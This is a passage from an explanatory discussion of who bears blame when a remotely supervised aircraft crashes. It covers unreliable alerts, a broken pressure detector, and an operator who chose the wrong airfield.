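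The company may deserve some of the blame if ten of every eleven alerts had been false and a manager had complained about each needless diversion, because it would in effect have taught its operators to wait. The manufacturer would have to explain why the alarm was so unreliable and why the aircraft did nothing when nobody answered. An operator who heard the warning and kept typing would still be partly responsible.

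The system never sent an alert. The detector had broken, and the screen showed normal pressure. The company had told the operator that the system would monitor the engine. The operator had no sign of trouble and no duty to look for one, so they are not to blame, although they should still describe what they saw.

Investigators would look instead at why the detector was broken. If the manufacturer required a test before every flight and the company skipped it to save time, the company is at fault. If the manufacturer required only one test a year, which could leave a broken detector in service for months, the fault is mainly in the design, and the regulator that approved it should also have to explain its decision. If the manual told the operator to monitor the engine while the company assigned other work, the company should be held responsible for the result because it gave the operator conflicting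 duties.

**The operator entered the wrong goal.** Here the alert worked and the operator responded within a minute, but chose the wrong one of two airfields with similar names. The aircraft flew there accurately, landed on a runway too short for it, and ran off the end into the building. The operator is accountable because choosing the airfield was their job and they could have checked their choice.

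How much blame the operator deserves is a separate question. Picking the wrong name from a list under time pressure is an ordinary slip, and the substitution test would probably show that others make it too. The manufacturer could have foreseen it. The aircraft's software had its weight and could have looked up the length of the runway, so a program that accepted the command without comparing the two was badly designed. If the company had the operator diverting three aircraft at once, it also made the slip more likely.
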